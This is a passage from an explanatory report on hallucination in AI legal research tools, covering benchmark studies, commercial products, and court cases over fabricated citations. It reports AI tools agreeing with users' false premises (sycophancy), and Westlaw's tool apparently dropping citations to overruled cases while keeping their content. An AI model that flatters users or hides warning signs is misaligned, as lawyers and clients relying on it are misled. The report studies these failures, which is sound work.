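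Other searches fail because they begin before the legal issue has been identified. One bar exam problem asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit against an airline over a death in a plane crash. Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material about motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, but the answer depended on the law of negligence. American law students learn to identify the legal issue first and then look for the governing rule, but the tool apparently skipped the first step. Newer products that draw up a research plan before searching may do better on such questions.

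Butler and Butler (2026), in *Legal RAG Bench*, measured how much the search step matters in a simple RAG system. They wrote 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria and tested every combination of three embedding models, which handle the search, and two language models, which write the answers. Average correctness ranged from 74 to 94 percent depending on the embedding model, but only from 80.7 to 82.3 percent depending on the language model.

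Better searches also reduced invention. The retrieved passages supported 97 percent of GPT-5.2's answers with the best embedding model and 82 percent with the worst. Butler and Butler infer that models invent less when they receive relevant text.

Both authors work at Isaacus, the company that makes the winning embedding model. They also worded the questions to resemble the relevant passages as little as possible, which makes the choice of search software matter more than it might in ordinary use. A twenty-point difference is still hard to dismiss, but it doesn't show that search is the main problem in every legal product. The counts for Westlaw's tool suggest that its main problem is something else.

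### Real cases that no longer govern

An AI research tool can state outdated law even when its search finds cases on the right subject. This happened in a trial run before the main test, when Lexis+ AI presented the "undue burden" standard from *Casey* as current abortion law. Since *Dobbs*, courts have applied rational basis review, a much more lenient test.

A search for text about undue burdens and abortion favors opinions that discuss the undue burden standard at length, and judges wrote many of those in the thirty years when *Casey* was good law. The tool cited one of them, *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*. The citator gave no warning because no court had overturned *Reynolds* itself. To catch the error, the software would also have had to check the authorities *Reynolds* relied on.

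Ask Practical Law AI made the same mistake with much better documents. All three articles it cited discussed the overruling of *Roe v. Wade* and *Casey*, and one mentioned the overturning of *Roe* in its title. The correct answer was already in the sources, so better retrieval would not have helped.

Lexis+ AI made a similar error about car searches in California. It presented the rule from a case called *Arturo D.* as current law and cited *People v. Lopez* in support, although *Lopez* is the decision that overruled *Arturo D.*

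Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, tested this skill separately from search. They gave language models the full text of US Supreme Court decisions that explicitly overruled earlier ones and asked which cases each decision overruled. Gemini 2.5 Pro named all the right cases in 73 percent of the 236 examples, and GPT-5 did so in 71 percent. Some of the other answers were partly right, such as when a model named only one of two overruled cases.

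The task was harder than it sounds because half of the opinions ran to more than 17,600 words. GPT-5 scored 82 percent on decisions since 1954 but only 35 percent on the 17 examples from before 1882. In a simpler version, the researchers named both cases and asked whether the later one had overruled the earlier, and GPT-5 wrongly answered no for 55 of the 236 pairs. Even leading models of 2025 still made errors when given the right document, though newer models may do better.

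The tools make errors about the rank of courts as well as the dates of rulings. Lexis+ AI's answer to one question was that the Eleventh Circuit had not settled what employees must prove about an employer's motives in certain retaliation claims. It cited that court's most recent controlling decision but treated older rulings by lower courts as if they carried equal weight. Westlaw's tool wrote that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law. No state court can do that, and the Nebraska opinion did not mention the US Supreme Court case.

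### A losing argument becomes the ruling

*United States v. Winter Rose Old Rock* shows how a model can misread a relevant opinion. The defendant argued that 18 U.S.C. § 3583, a federal statute on supervision after prison, was unconstitutional. The Tenth Circuit rejected the argument and explained why the case differed from *Haymond*, where the Supreme Court had found one application of one subsection of the statute unconstitutional.

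Westlaw's tool wrote that *Winter Rose Old Rock* had recognized § 3583 as unconstitutional. The case is real and concerns the right statute, but the tool presented the defendant's losing argument as the court's conclusion. A lawyer who cited the case to challenge the statute would be relying on a decision that upheld it.

Westlaw's tool made the same kind of mistake with a single sentence from *Bragg v. Linden Research*. The judge wrote that Linden, the defendant and the company behind the online game Second Life, had announced that it would recognize players' intellectual property in what they created. The tool reported that the court itself had recognized the players' intellectual property.

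A tool can also mistake the decision under appeal for the appeal court's own ruling, because the appeal court has to describe the decision it is reviewing. In *Doo v. Packwood*, a California court reversed a finding that a ban on running a grocery store in a building was unenforceable. Westlaw's tool gave the reversed finding as the result of the case. Lexis+ AI made a comparable error when it described a Missouri law against unauthorized camping on state land and cited *Byrd v. State*, without mentioning that the Missouri Supreme Court had struck down the law in that case.

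Judges usually set out a position before rejecting it, so an opinion against a claim can contain many sentences that appear to support it. Breaking opinions into short passages probably increases the risk of misreading them, since the sentence that rejects the claim may be several pages away.

### Citations that disappear

Magesh and colleagues suspect that Westlaw's tool suppressed citations to red-flagged cases. In their example, the tool described the equity clean-up doctrine, which allows a court hearing an equitable claim, such as a request for an injunction, to decide related legal claims as well. The tool stated the rule correctly with a citation, but then added an exception, without a citation, for cases where the facts behind the equitable claim turn out to be unproven. The wording of the exception appeared only in a search result below the answer, a 2003 decision by a Missouri appeals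 court. The Missouri Supreme Court had overruled that decision on this issue in 2004.

If the researchers are right, the software removed the citation to an overruled case but kept the statement of law that came from it. A lawyer could have clicked on the citation, seen the flag and investigated. Without it, the exception looked like an ordinary qualification to a properly cited rule. Lawyers often see familiar law stated without a citation and may not think to check it. In this tool, however, a missing citation could mean that the source had been overruled, so the claims most likely to be false would also be the hardest to check.

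The evidence for this is circumstantial because the researchers could not see how the tool assigned its citations. They saw no citations to red-flagged cases in the answers they graded, although some of those answers discussed such cases.

Removing flagged cases before the model writes would prevent this problem, but it would also discard cases that are still good law on other points. Showing the flag next to the citation would keep those cases available while warning the reader.

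### Agreeing with a mistaken user

Sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users who are wrong, was the least common of the four causes. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for a case showing that negligent government action can violate due process rights, it explained that intentional interference can do so but negligence cannot, and it cited cases for both points.

The figures are low partly because few of the test questions had a false premise, and Ask Practical Law AI declined to answer nearly all of those that did.

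### Eight systems built in a laboratory

Outsiders cannot replace the search software in a commercial tool to see whether its errors go away. Researchers at the University of Luxembourg could make such comparisons because they built eight RAG systems of their own. They paired each of four language models with two search methods: BM25, which matches keywords, and E5, which compares embeddings. Each system answered questions in English about the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, and in French about Luxembourg's civil code.

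*Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) presents ClaimRAG-LAW, a benchmark of 317 questions with reference answers. GPT-4 generated the questions and answers, and one legal expert validated them. To grade an answer, software divides it into separate factual claims, and a language model checks whether the reference answer or the retrieved passages support each claim. A claim counts as hallucinated if neither does.

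The same team reported detailed results in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*. Each cell in the table gives, in order, the average number of claims per answer, the percentage of claims that were hallucinated, and the percentage of answers with at least one hallucinated claim. The team used GPT-4o but labels it GPT-4.

| System | GDPR | Civil code |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 + Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6 / 4.6% / 29.5% | 6.1 / 17.9% / 45.8% |
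| BM25 + Mixtral 8x7B | 10.1 / 3.4% / 20.1% | 6.4 / 16.4% / 41.1% |
| BM25 + GPT-4 | 13.5 / 2.9% / 30.9% | 6.9 / 4.1% / 15.5% |
| BM25 + GPT-5 | 17.9 / 1.5% / 20.1% | 7.5 / 1.2% / 8.3% |
| E5 + Llama 3.1 8B | 9.2 / 9.5% / 48.3% | 5.7 / 11.2% / 32.1% |
| E5 + Mixtral 8x7B | 6.0 / 4.7% / 21.5% | 4.0 / 4.7% / 13.7% |
| E5 + GPT-4 | 6.9 / 3.0% / 20.1% | 4.3 / 3.3% / 9.5% |
| E5 + GPT-5 | 9.5 / 5.6% / 36.2% | 6.2 / 4.9% / 22.0% |

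Most of the answers with hallucinated claims had only one. On both legal texts, GPT-5 did better than GPT-4 with the keyword search but worse with the embedding search.

A legal expert from outside the team then wrote 142 new questions, half on each text, and the team ran them through the six systems that did not use Mixtral. This time GPT-5 had a higher answer-level rate than GPT-4 in all four comparisons. With the embedding search, GPT-5's rate was 18 percent against GPT-4's 4 percent on the GDPR, and 25 percent against 9 percent on the civil code. The team concludes that the new questions confirm the earlier pattern. That holds for the small Llama model, which was generally weak, but the keyword system with GPT-5, which had performed best on the original questions, fell to fourth of six on the GDPR and tied for fourth on the civil code.

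On a stricter measure, which counts only claims that contradict the evidence, GPT-5 had a lower claim-level rate than GPT-4 in all four comparisons on the expert's questions. But this measure is unreliable, because Das and colleagues found that the automatic checker was very poor at recognizing contradictions. Of the seven contradicted claims their expert identified about the GDPR, the checker found one, and it raised nearly 40 false alarms. It found 8 of the 24 contradicted claims about the civil code. Some of the strict rates are also higher than the ordinary rates, which should be impossible if they count only the worst of the same errors.

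The comparison of language models has another weakness. The keyword search retrieved support for about 65 percent of the claims in the civil code reference answers when used with Llama and Mixtral, but about 90 percent with GPT-4 and GPT-5. The search runs before the model writes anything, so these figures should have been almost the same. Llama and Mixtral's poor results may therefore be partly due to worse retrieved passages.

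The expert's questions suggest that false premises remain a problem. One original question was how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, although it has no such requirement. On the expert's questions of this type, the GPT-5 systems made at least one unsupported claim in 23 to 39 percent of answers, and the GPT-4 systems in 6 to 23 percent. The checker did not record whether accepting the false premise caused an unsupported claim, so these percentages do not directly measure sycophancy.

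None of these figures is a reliable estimate of a commercial product's error rate. Each laboratory system searched a single legal text, with no competing courts, overruled cases or citator. The definition of hallucination is also more lenient in one way, because a claim passes if any retrieved passage supports it, even if that passage doesn't govern the question. The Lexis+ AI answer about undue burdens could have passed this test, since *Reynolds* described the standard as good law.

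### Why longer answers contain more errors

On the GDPR questions, the keyword system with GPT-5 and the embedding system with GPT-4 both hallucinated in 20.1 percent of answers. A claim from the GPT-4 system was twice as likely to be hallucinated, but the GPT-5 system had more chances to hallucinate in each answer because it made about 18 claims, compared with about 7 for the GPT-4 system.

If each claim has a probability *p* of being right, independently of the others, an answer with *n* claims has a probability of 1 − *p*ⁿ of containing at least one error. If each claim is right 98 percent of the time, a ten-claim answer contains an error about 18 percent of the time. To reduce that to 5 percent, each claim would have to be right about 99.5 percent of the time.

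The formula works fairly well for the two systems that tied. It predicts that 24 percent of the GPT-5 system's answers and 19 percent of the GPT-4 system's answers would contain a hallucination. It is less accurate for the embedding system with Llama, predicting 60 percent when the actual figure was 48 percent. Llama's errors probably clustered, with several in some answers, which left more answers than expected without any.

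Individual claims may also become less reliable as an answer gets longer. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths and used software to check the facts against Wikipedia and Google. About 94.5 percent of the facts were right in 100-word biographies and 90.5 percent in 500-word ones. One mistake made the next fact only slightly more likely to be wrong. Accuracy fell mainly because the model used up the facts it had learned most reliably and moved on to less certain ones.

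GPT-4o wrote these biographies from memory. A legal database gives a model more material, so the decline may be smaller in an AI legal research tool, but making more claims would still raise the risk. Vendors could lower the answer-level rate by shortening answers, but a short answer is no safer for a client if it omits the exception that decides the case.

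## How do the tools compare with general chatbots and with lawyers?

General chatbots do badly on legal questions when they answer from memory. In the Stanford test, GPT-4, working without documents, hallucinated more often than any of the legal products. ChatGPT, which can now search the web, was as accurate as three smaller legal products in Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025). All four scored higher than lawyers who worked without generative AI, although the scoring probably favored the longer answers AI products tend to write. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters did not take part in *VLAIR*.

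### Chatbots answering from memory

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) tested how accurately four language models from 2023 answered questions about American case law. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2, and none had access to a legal database. The researchers randomly selected 5,000 cases from each level of the federal courts, which are the district courts (where trials take place), the appeals courts and the Supreme Court. They then asked the models 14 kinds of question in more than 800,000 queries.

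For nine kinds of question, such as who wrote an opinion or whether it affirmed the lower court's decision, the team could check the reply against existing records. No database has answers to the other five kinds, such as what a case's central holding was, so the team asked each of these questions twice and used GPT-4 to look for contradictions between the replies. At least one of two contradictory replies must be wrong, but matching replies can both be wrong, so this method gives only a minimum hallucination rate.

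Hallucination rates on the questions with recorded answers ranged from 58 percent for GPT-4 to 88 percent for Llama 2. The Hill, covering an earlier version of the paper, reported 69 percent for GPT-3.5 and 72 percent for PaLM 2. The next table shows how often GPT-4 hallucinated on four of the questions.

| Question | Supreme Court | Appeals courts | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which court decided the case? | 0% | 49% | 83% |
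| Who wrote the opinion? | 80% | 95% | 92% |
| Did the court affirm or reverse? | 40% | 49% | Not asked |
| What is the central holding? | At least 60% | At least 83% | At least 77% |

The zero in the first row is less impressive than it looks, because the prompt included a citation to the *U.S. Reports*, which contains only Supreme Court cases. GPT-4 did about as well as random guessing when asked whether an appeals court had affirmed or reversed.

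The models did better on famous cases, and their error rates fell sharply for roughly the most prominent tenth of Supreme Court decisions. They also did better on cases from the Second, Third and Ninth Circuits, which include New York, Pennsylvania and California, than on cases from circuits in the middle of the country. A litigant with an ordinary dispute in a less prominent court is therefore the most likely to get a wrong answer.

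The prompt could matter as much as the model. GPT-4 hallucinated 0.1 percent of the time when Dahl and colleagues simply asked it for a quotation from an appeals court opinion, but 64 percent of the time when the prompt included three example questions with answers. They counted a refusal as a non-hallucination, so the most likely explanation is that GPT-4 usually declined the plain request and that the examples led it to attempt an answer.

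The 58 percent figure is a poor estimate of what a lawyer using ChatGPT in 2023 would have seen. Dahl and colleagues spread their sample evenly over years and places, going back to 1794 for the Supreme Court, so it included many old and obscure cases that few people would ask about. A database could also answer many of the questions in seconds. They predicted that models with access to a database would "soon solve or at least mask" such errors, and the Stanford test confirmed this for factual recall.

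Without search, models still recall exact citations very poorly. *LegalCiteBench* (2026) contains about 24,000 test items built from 1,000 US court opinions. Even the strongest models scored below 7 out of 100 when they had to supply or complete a specific citation from memory. Larger models and models with extra training on legal text did little better.

### Eight generations of ChatGPT

A model writing a brief has an easier task in one respect, because it can choose which cases to cite and will tend to choose ones it learned in training. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, measured how often models invent cases when they have this choice. They collected court filings that contained AI-invented citations, reconstructed prompts that might have produced the filings, and gave the same 92 prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1.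 One prompt was for an objection to a magistrate judge's recommendation that a woman pay court fees, and it listed her income, debts and arguments.

The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, and the team checked all of them in Westlaw and CourtListener, a free database of court opinions. A citation counted as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if its name and its volume and page number pointed to different cases. About 25 percent of citations from the GPT-3.5 models were hallucinated. The rate fell to 1.23 percent for an early version of GPT-4o, released in mid-2024, and then rose to 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1 in late 2025, an increase too large to be explained by chance.

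The meaning of the trend depends on whether the models could search the web, which Liu and colleagues do not mention in describing the experiment. They say only that each model was once the free default on the ChatGPT site. The site no longer offers most of these models, so the team probably used OpenAI's programming interface, where search is off unless the user turns it on. If search was off, the figures show how accurately each model cites case law without looking it up, and someone who uses ChatGPT with search should see fewer invented cases. If search was on, the result is more worrying, because GPT-5.1 could have looked up each case before citing it.

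The rise also has no obvious cause. Newer models cite less famous cases than GPT-3.5 did, and these are harder to recall. But GPT-4o cited the most obscure cases and had the lowest rate.

These rates are per claim, and a brief contains many citations. If each prompt produced one document, the average document had about 11 citations. If errors are also independent, a rate of 1.23 percent would put at least one invented case in about 13 percent of documents, and a rate of 6.57 percent would put one in about 53 percent. GPT-5.1 probably does worse than these estimates, since newer models put more citations in each document.

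The prompts came from filings that contained errors, so they may be harder than average. But the test caught only the crudest errors, and a real case cited for a point it does not support would pass.

### ChatGPT, three legal products and a group of lawyers

Vals AI gave the same questions to ChatGPT, legal products and human lawyers. Law firms including Reed Smith, Paul Hastings and Paul Weiss supplied 200 questions typical of private practice, along with model answers and the sources they expected. Vals AI later dropped one question because it named the wrong jurisdiction.

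Vals AI tested four products: Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and the version of ChatGPT sold to teams, which searches the web by default. It collected their answers in the first three weeks of July 2025. For comparison, a US law firm supplied lawyers who had experience doing research for clients. The lawyers received the same questions and instructions, had two weeks, and could use any resource except generative AI.

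At least two lawyers or law librarians scored each answer without knowing where it came from, and a third checked every score of zero. Accuracy counted for 50 percent of the total score, authoritativeness (whether the answer cited relevant and valid sources) for 40 percent, and clarity and presentation for 10 percent.

Overall, the AI products scored between 74 and 78 percent, and the lawyers scored 69 percent. LawSites reports accuracy scores of 81 percent for Counsel Stack, 80 percent for both Alexi and ChatGPT, 79 percent for Midpage and 71 percent for the lawyers.

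The legal products averaged 76 percent on authoritativeness, and ChatGPT scored 70 percent. Authoritativeness makes up 40 percent of the total score, so this six-point gap adds 2.4 points to the legal products' overall lead over ChatGPT, which is most of that small lead. Counsel Stack scored highest on all three criteria and the lawyers scored lowest, so they would rank first and last under any weighting.

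Results varied across the ten types of question:

- ChatGPT was more accurate than the average legal product on five types and level on one.
- The legal products cited better sources on every type except questions that needed the most recent information, where access to the open web helped ChatGPT.
- The lawyers beat the AI products on four types. Vals AI attributes this to their grasp of context, their judgment and their handling of several jurisdictions at once.
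- On the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, scores were 14 points lower on average. Only ChatGPT did equally well on both kinds.

The AI tools and the lawyers all had trouble with a question that required a survey of all 50 states. Counsel Stack timed out, and Alexi summarized an incomplete secondary source. ChatGPT and the lawyers gave correct answers but cited poor sources.

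Vals AI also reports that the AI products outscored the lawyers on 150 questions, by an average of 31 points, and that where the lawyers won, their average margin was 9 points. These margins imply an average lead of about 21 points for the AI products, but their lead in the overall scores was between 5 and 9 points. Vals AI may have compared the lawyers with the best of the four AI answers to each question, which could explain the difference.

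The questions were easier than the Stanford ones in that each included an instruction on where to look, such as "Search federal case law to answer this question." These hints made it harder to rely on law from the wrong place, a common cause of hallucinations in the Stanford test.

### An accuracy of 80 percent

An accuracy score of 80 percent does not imply a hallucination rate of 20 percent, because it is an average of marks on a scale from 0 to 3:

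- 3 points for a correct answer with at most minor omissions
- 2 points for a correct conclusion with minor errors or omissions
- 1 point for a correct conclusion with problems serious enough to make the whole answer unreliable
- 0 points for a wrong answer or none at all

An average of 80 percent is 2.4 points out of 3. For every 100 answers, a product could reach that average with 80 perfect answers and 20 wrong ones, or with 40 perfect answers and 60 that scored 2 points each. In the second case, no answer would reach the wrong conclusion, but 60 would have some error or omission.

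The tools lost some marks for reasons other than false statements. Because of technical faults, Counsel Stack returned no response to four questions and Midpage returned none to three. Midpage and ChatGPT each reported that they could not find the right documents for eight questions, and Alexi did so for two.

The hallucination rate could also be higher than 20 percent. A misgrounded answer, which the Stanford test counted as a hallucination, could earn full marks for accuracy and lose marks only for authoritativeness. The published scores do not show how many such answers there were.

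### Why the lawyers may have lost marks

The lawyers scored lower than the AI products, but not necessarily because they were wrong more often. They had fewer scores of zero, and Vals AI believes they lost marks mainly because their short, direct answers left out parts of the model answer.

One question was whether the Federal Trade Commission has jurisdiction over nonprofit organizations or trade associations. The model answer gave the general rule that it does not, with several exceptions for groups that pursue their members' financial interests. The AI products explained the exceptions at length and scored between 80 and 100 percent. The lawyers scored 18 percent, partly because they offered little explanation beyond the statute's definition and one court ruling, and partly because the graders found that the ruling was not authoritative.

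The lawyers did much better than the AI products when a question depended on how professionals use a term. For example, one question was about remedies in California when a "sponsor" sells through an unlicensed "broker". The lawyers recognized these as terms from the securities business, found the right section of the Corporations Code and scored 100 percent. Some of the AI products treated it as a real estate question, and their scores ranged from 3 to 80 percent.

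The study's conditions may also have hurt the lawyers' results. Artificial Lawyer points out that they had no strong incentive to keep researching and no supervising partner to send the work back. LawSites reports that they averaged about 23 minutes per question, while the AI products answered in seconds or minutes. The result therefore describes competent lawyers working quickly on questions from strangers. A lawyer who knows the client and can ask what the question is for might do considerably better, but AI products would probably also benefit from follow-up questions, which the study did not allow.

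### Who did not take part

LawSites reports that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis chose not to take part and gave no reason. vLex entered Vincent AI but withdrew before publication, as the study allowed, and said that the study was not designed for enterprise AI tools. The legal products that tied with ChatGPT therefore came from three smaller companies. Products with larger case collections and a citator might have scored higher, especially for authoritativeness, but we can't tell without their results.

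Vals AI discloses a customer relationship with one or more of the participants but does not name them. This is unlikely to have affected individual marks, because outside graders scored the answers without knowing which product they came from. However, Vals AI chose the criteria and the rules for taking part.

Tara Waters, a consultant who worked on the study, told Artificial Lawyer that it did not include research for court filings, which is where public chatbots have caused the most trouble. This helps explain why its results differ from those of the experiment on eight generations of ChatGPT. A chatbot that searches the web can answer a focused research question well, but the same company's models can still invent cases when someone asks for a complete legal document with citations.

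According to LLRX, in a trial with 127 law students, those who used Vincent AI, a larger vendor's product, produced about as many hallucinations as those who used no AI. Students who used o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model without a legal database, wrote better analysis but introduced hallucinations. The trial measured the work of people using the tools, so it doesn't show the error rate of either tool alone.

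### All the marks or none

Vals AI's next study of legal research, *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), tested 13 general-purpose models on 413 questions about US law. Fifteen practicing attorneys wrote and reviewed the questions and listed the points that a correct answer to each must contain, nine on average. In the main score, an answer passes only if it includes every point and all of its citations check out.

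The models worked as agents, choosing what to look up and when to stop. Each had up to three hours per question to search the web and CourtListener, open documents and return to what it had found. A language model graded the answers, after a trial in which its grades agreed with attorneys' grades about as well as the attorneys agreed with each other.

One published question asks whether a Virginia trucking company can stop paying the finance firm that owns its two leased refrigerated trailers, after both trailers broke down and the manufacturer went bankrupt. A correct answer had to cover 12 points. Claude Opus 4.8 cited eight valid authorities but failed because it missed one point. Kimi K2.6 failed because it cited no authority, although it covered all 12 points.

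The table gives results for seven of the 13 models. Partial credit is the share of available marks a model earned, where more important points are worth more marks.

| Model | Passed, with search | Partial credit, with search | Passed, without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.9% | 85.4% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.0% | 83.4% | 6.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.5% | 85.6% | 7.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 31.2% | 82.7% | 3.4% |
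| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30.8% | 83.2% | 6.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 15.5% | 75.3% | 2.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 12.6% | 68.0% | 2.2% |

The differences among the top three could be due to chance. The effect of search is too large for that, since the weakest model with search passed more often than the strongest model without it. This is the clearest evidence that a general model's legal ability now depends heavily on what it can look up. But searching more did not reliably help. Kimi K2.6 made about 112 tool calls per question, and Claude Opus 4.8 made about 29.

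The partial credit scores resemble the accuracy scores in the 2025 study, and the pass rates show how much such an average can leave out. Across all the models, 29.5 percent of answers missed at least one of the most heavily weighted points, which always include the central legal conclusion. This is probably the study's closest figure to a rate of seriously deficient answers, although it averages strong and weak models together.

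The failure rate also does not measure hallucination, because a true answer fails if it omits a required exception, and an answer with an extra false statement can pass if none of the listed points covers that statement. Pass rates also depend on how many points the attorneys listed. Models passed 41.8 percent of the time on questions with six points or fewer and 15.2 percent on questions with 13 or more.

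Models passed 20.4 percent of the questions that required them to reconcile several authorities, such as conflicting precedents or the laws of different states, and 29.9 percent of the others. Every model did worse on the first kind. Scores in the 2025 study were also lower on questions about several jurisdictions.

Questions about whether a rule was still good law were no harder than average, which is surprising given how often the legal products relied on outdated cases. This may be because these questions raise the issue explicitly, while in the Stanford examples the tools had to detect unprompted that the law had changed.

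Drozdov and colleagues did not test any commercial legal research product, and they report no score for lawyers answering the same questions. Lawyers who write short answers might also miss one required point out of nine, so the 43 percent pass rate may be less poor than it sounds. Liu and colleagues note that CourtListener does not show whether a case is still good law, so the models also had no citator.

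### Newer models

Scores have risen since the paper's tests, which covered models released between February and June 2026. On November 5, Gemini 4 Carbon led the 91 models on the public leaderboard, Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), with a pass rate of 55.77 percent. Muse Spark 1.3 Max, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 followed with 55.29 percent each.

The leaderboard figures differ slightly from the paper's because they appear to come from a smaller set of questions. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the further training of large models, describes the benchmark as 208 questions that Vals AI keeps private. On 208 questions, 55.77 percent is 116 passes and 55.29 percent is 115, so the first-place model passed only one more question than each of the next three. Price did not track quality among these four models. Muse Spark 1.3 Max cost $0.59 per question to run, and Claude Fable 5.1 cost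 $23.06.

The averages hide large differences between fields. The best score was 80 percent on health law and 45.5 percent (10 of 22 questions) on family law. People who use a general chatbot instead of a lawyer may well ask about divorce or custody, where these results suggest the answers are much less likely to be complete.

Newer versions did not always do better. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 48.08 percent of the questions, its successor GPT-6 Sol 28.85 percent, and GPT-6.1 Sol 38.46 percent. GPT-6 Sol may have done worse than GPT-5.6 Sol partly because it spent less time on each question, an average of 24 minutes compared with 77. A firm that has approved a chatbot for legal research would therefore need to test it again when the developer replaces the model or changes how long it works.

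## Do users catch the errors before they reach a court?

Users do not reliably catch errors before they reach a court. By late November 2026, a public database listed more than 2,300 court decisions about AI-fabricated material in legal filings, and some of that material came from lawyers who had used specialist legal products. Nobody knows what share of errors users catch, because there is no public record of the errors lawyers correct before filing.

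The first such case to become widely known was *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline. The airline's lawyers told the court that they could not find the decisions that ChatGPT had invented for the passenger's brief. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned two of the passenger's lawyers, writing that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" Appeals courts have since quoted that line to other lawyers, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). The software developer Simon Willison suspected at the time that the publicity would keep many lawyers from making the same mistake. Two years later, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) called that assumption naive.

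### Counting the errors that courts notice

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, started the AI Hallucination Cases database in April 2025 because he had found little data on the problem. It listed 2,334 cases on November 23, 2026, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Charlotin finds cases through referrals and targeted searches, and uses software to extract and tag the details.

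Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a decision if the court discusses the use of AI more than in passing and finds or implies that a party relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's allegation is not enough. Charlotin makes an exception for some decisions in which nobody confirmed that AI was involved, and describes this as a judgment call.

About 60 percent of the 1,058 US cases in the database at the start of June 2026 involved people representing themselves, and about 40 percent involved lawyers, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Worldwide, Hicks counted more than 800 cases involving lawyers in mid-November, over a third of the total.

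The tags appear to be fairly reliable. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2025) checked 117 entries on American lawyers and dropped only three, because two concerned self-represented litigants and one was a duplicate. The geographical split is harder to interpret. The legal software vendor Vaquill (2026) reported in October that 1,492 of 2,184 cases came from the United States, but Charlotin told Robert that his American coverage is strong because court information is more accessible there. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 British cases that month by counting suspected as well as confirmed ones.

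The database cannot provide an error rate because Charlotin can observe only the final number of cases. That number depends on how many filings people prepare with AI, what share of those contain hallucinated material, what share of the faulty ones somebody notices, and what share of those lead to a decision that he finds. The database would have 2,500 entries if people had made 100,000 AI-assisted filings, 5 percent contained hallucinated material, and half of the faulty ones ended up in it. It would also have 2,500 entries if people had made a million such filings, 25 percent were faulty, and 1 percent of those ended up in it.

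Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026) compares about 955 documented cases with roughly 40 million US court cases filed since January 2023. The ratio, about 1 in 42,000, is not an error rate, because many of the 40 million cases may have involved no AI and the 955 exclude errors that nobody noticed.

The same problem makes it hard to interpret changes over time. The Fifth Circuit (2026) wrote in February that the growing problem of hallucinated citations "shows no sign of abating". Robert reports that the database's quarterly count then fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools. That is plausible, but lawyers may also be checking more carefully, courts may be writing about the problem less often, or the remaining errors may be harder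 to spot.

### When the lawyer used a legal product

Most of the filings came from people who had used general chatbots, according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). Chatbots are also very popular, so this does not show that they are riskier per use. Hicks cites an industry report in which most legal professionals said they used general-purpose AI at work.

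The Sixth Circuit sentencing appeal *United States v. Farris* (2026) involved a specialist product, CoCounsel. Farris's court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, filed two briefs. The judges first became suspicious because the main brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results". They then found three quotations that did not appear in the cited sources.

| What the brief claimed | What the judges found |
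|---|---|
| The commentary on the federal Sentencing Guidelines says that mere presence or knowledge does not make someone a participant | The commentary is real, but the quoted words are not in it |
| *United States v. Washington* reversed an enhancement on similar facts | The court had upheld the enhancement, and the quoted words are not in the opinion |
| *United States v. Anthony* vacated an enhancement because there was no evidence that the defendant directed anyone | The court had vacated it over a counting method that was irrelevant to Farris, the defendant had conceded that he directed others, and the quoted words are not in the opinion |

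Howe explained that a staff member had uploaded documents from the trial court to CoCounsel, which produced a first draft. He then worked on the draft for six hours and repeated the process for the reply brief. He conceded that AI had produced the false quotations and that his briefs misrepresented both cases.

On this account, CoCounsel produced a draft that attributed invented wording and false holdings to real authorities, and Howe filed it without adequately checking it. Reading *Washington* would have shown that the case went the other way. The opinion does not reproduce the draft or the instructions given to CoCounsel, so the division of blame rests on Howe's own account. This use of the product also differs from the one in the Stanford study, since Howe's office asked the software to draft a brief, not to answer a research question.

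A lawyer who checked only that each authority existed would have found nothing wrong with this brief. According to Advocate's *How AI introduces errors into your documents*, a real case cited for a point it does not support will also pass a KeyCite search, and a quick skim may confirm that the case concerns a related area of law. The judges held that citing real authorities did not absolve Howe. They also cited the study by Magesh and colleagues when they warned lawyers to learn the weaknesses of a tool, even one sold by a trusted legal provider.

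The court refused to pay Howe for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline. It also ordered new briefs from a different lawyer, so Farris had to wait longer for a decision on his sentence.

A lawyer for State Farm in a Los Angeles lawsuit was mistaken about which product she was using. Homeowner Fa'alagilagi Meni-Siliga had sued the insurer and others over the failed rebuilding of her home after a fire. CalMatters' *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit* quotes a court filing in which the lawyer, Jacquelene Robinson, confirmed that eight of her filings contained seven citations to cases "that simply didn't exist", along with wrong case titles and invented quotations.

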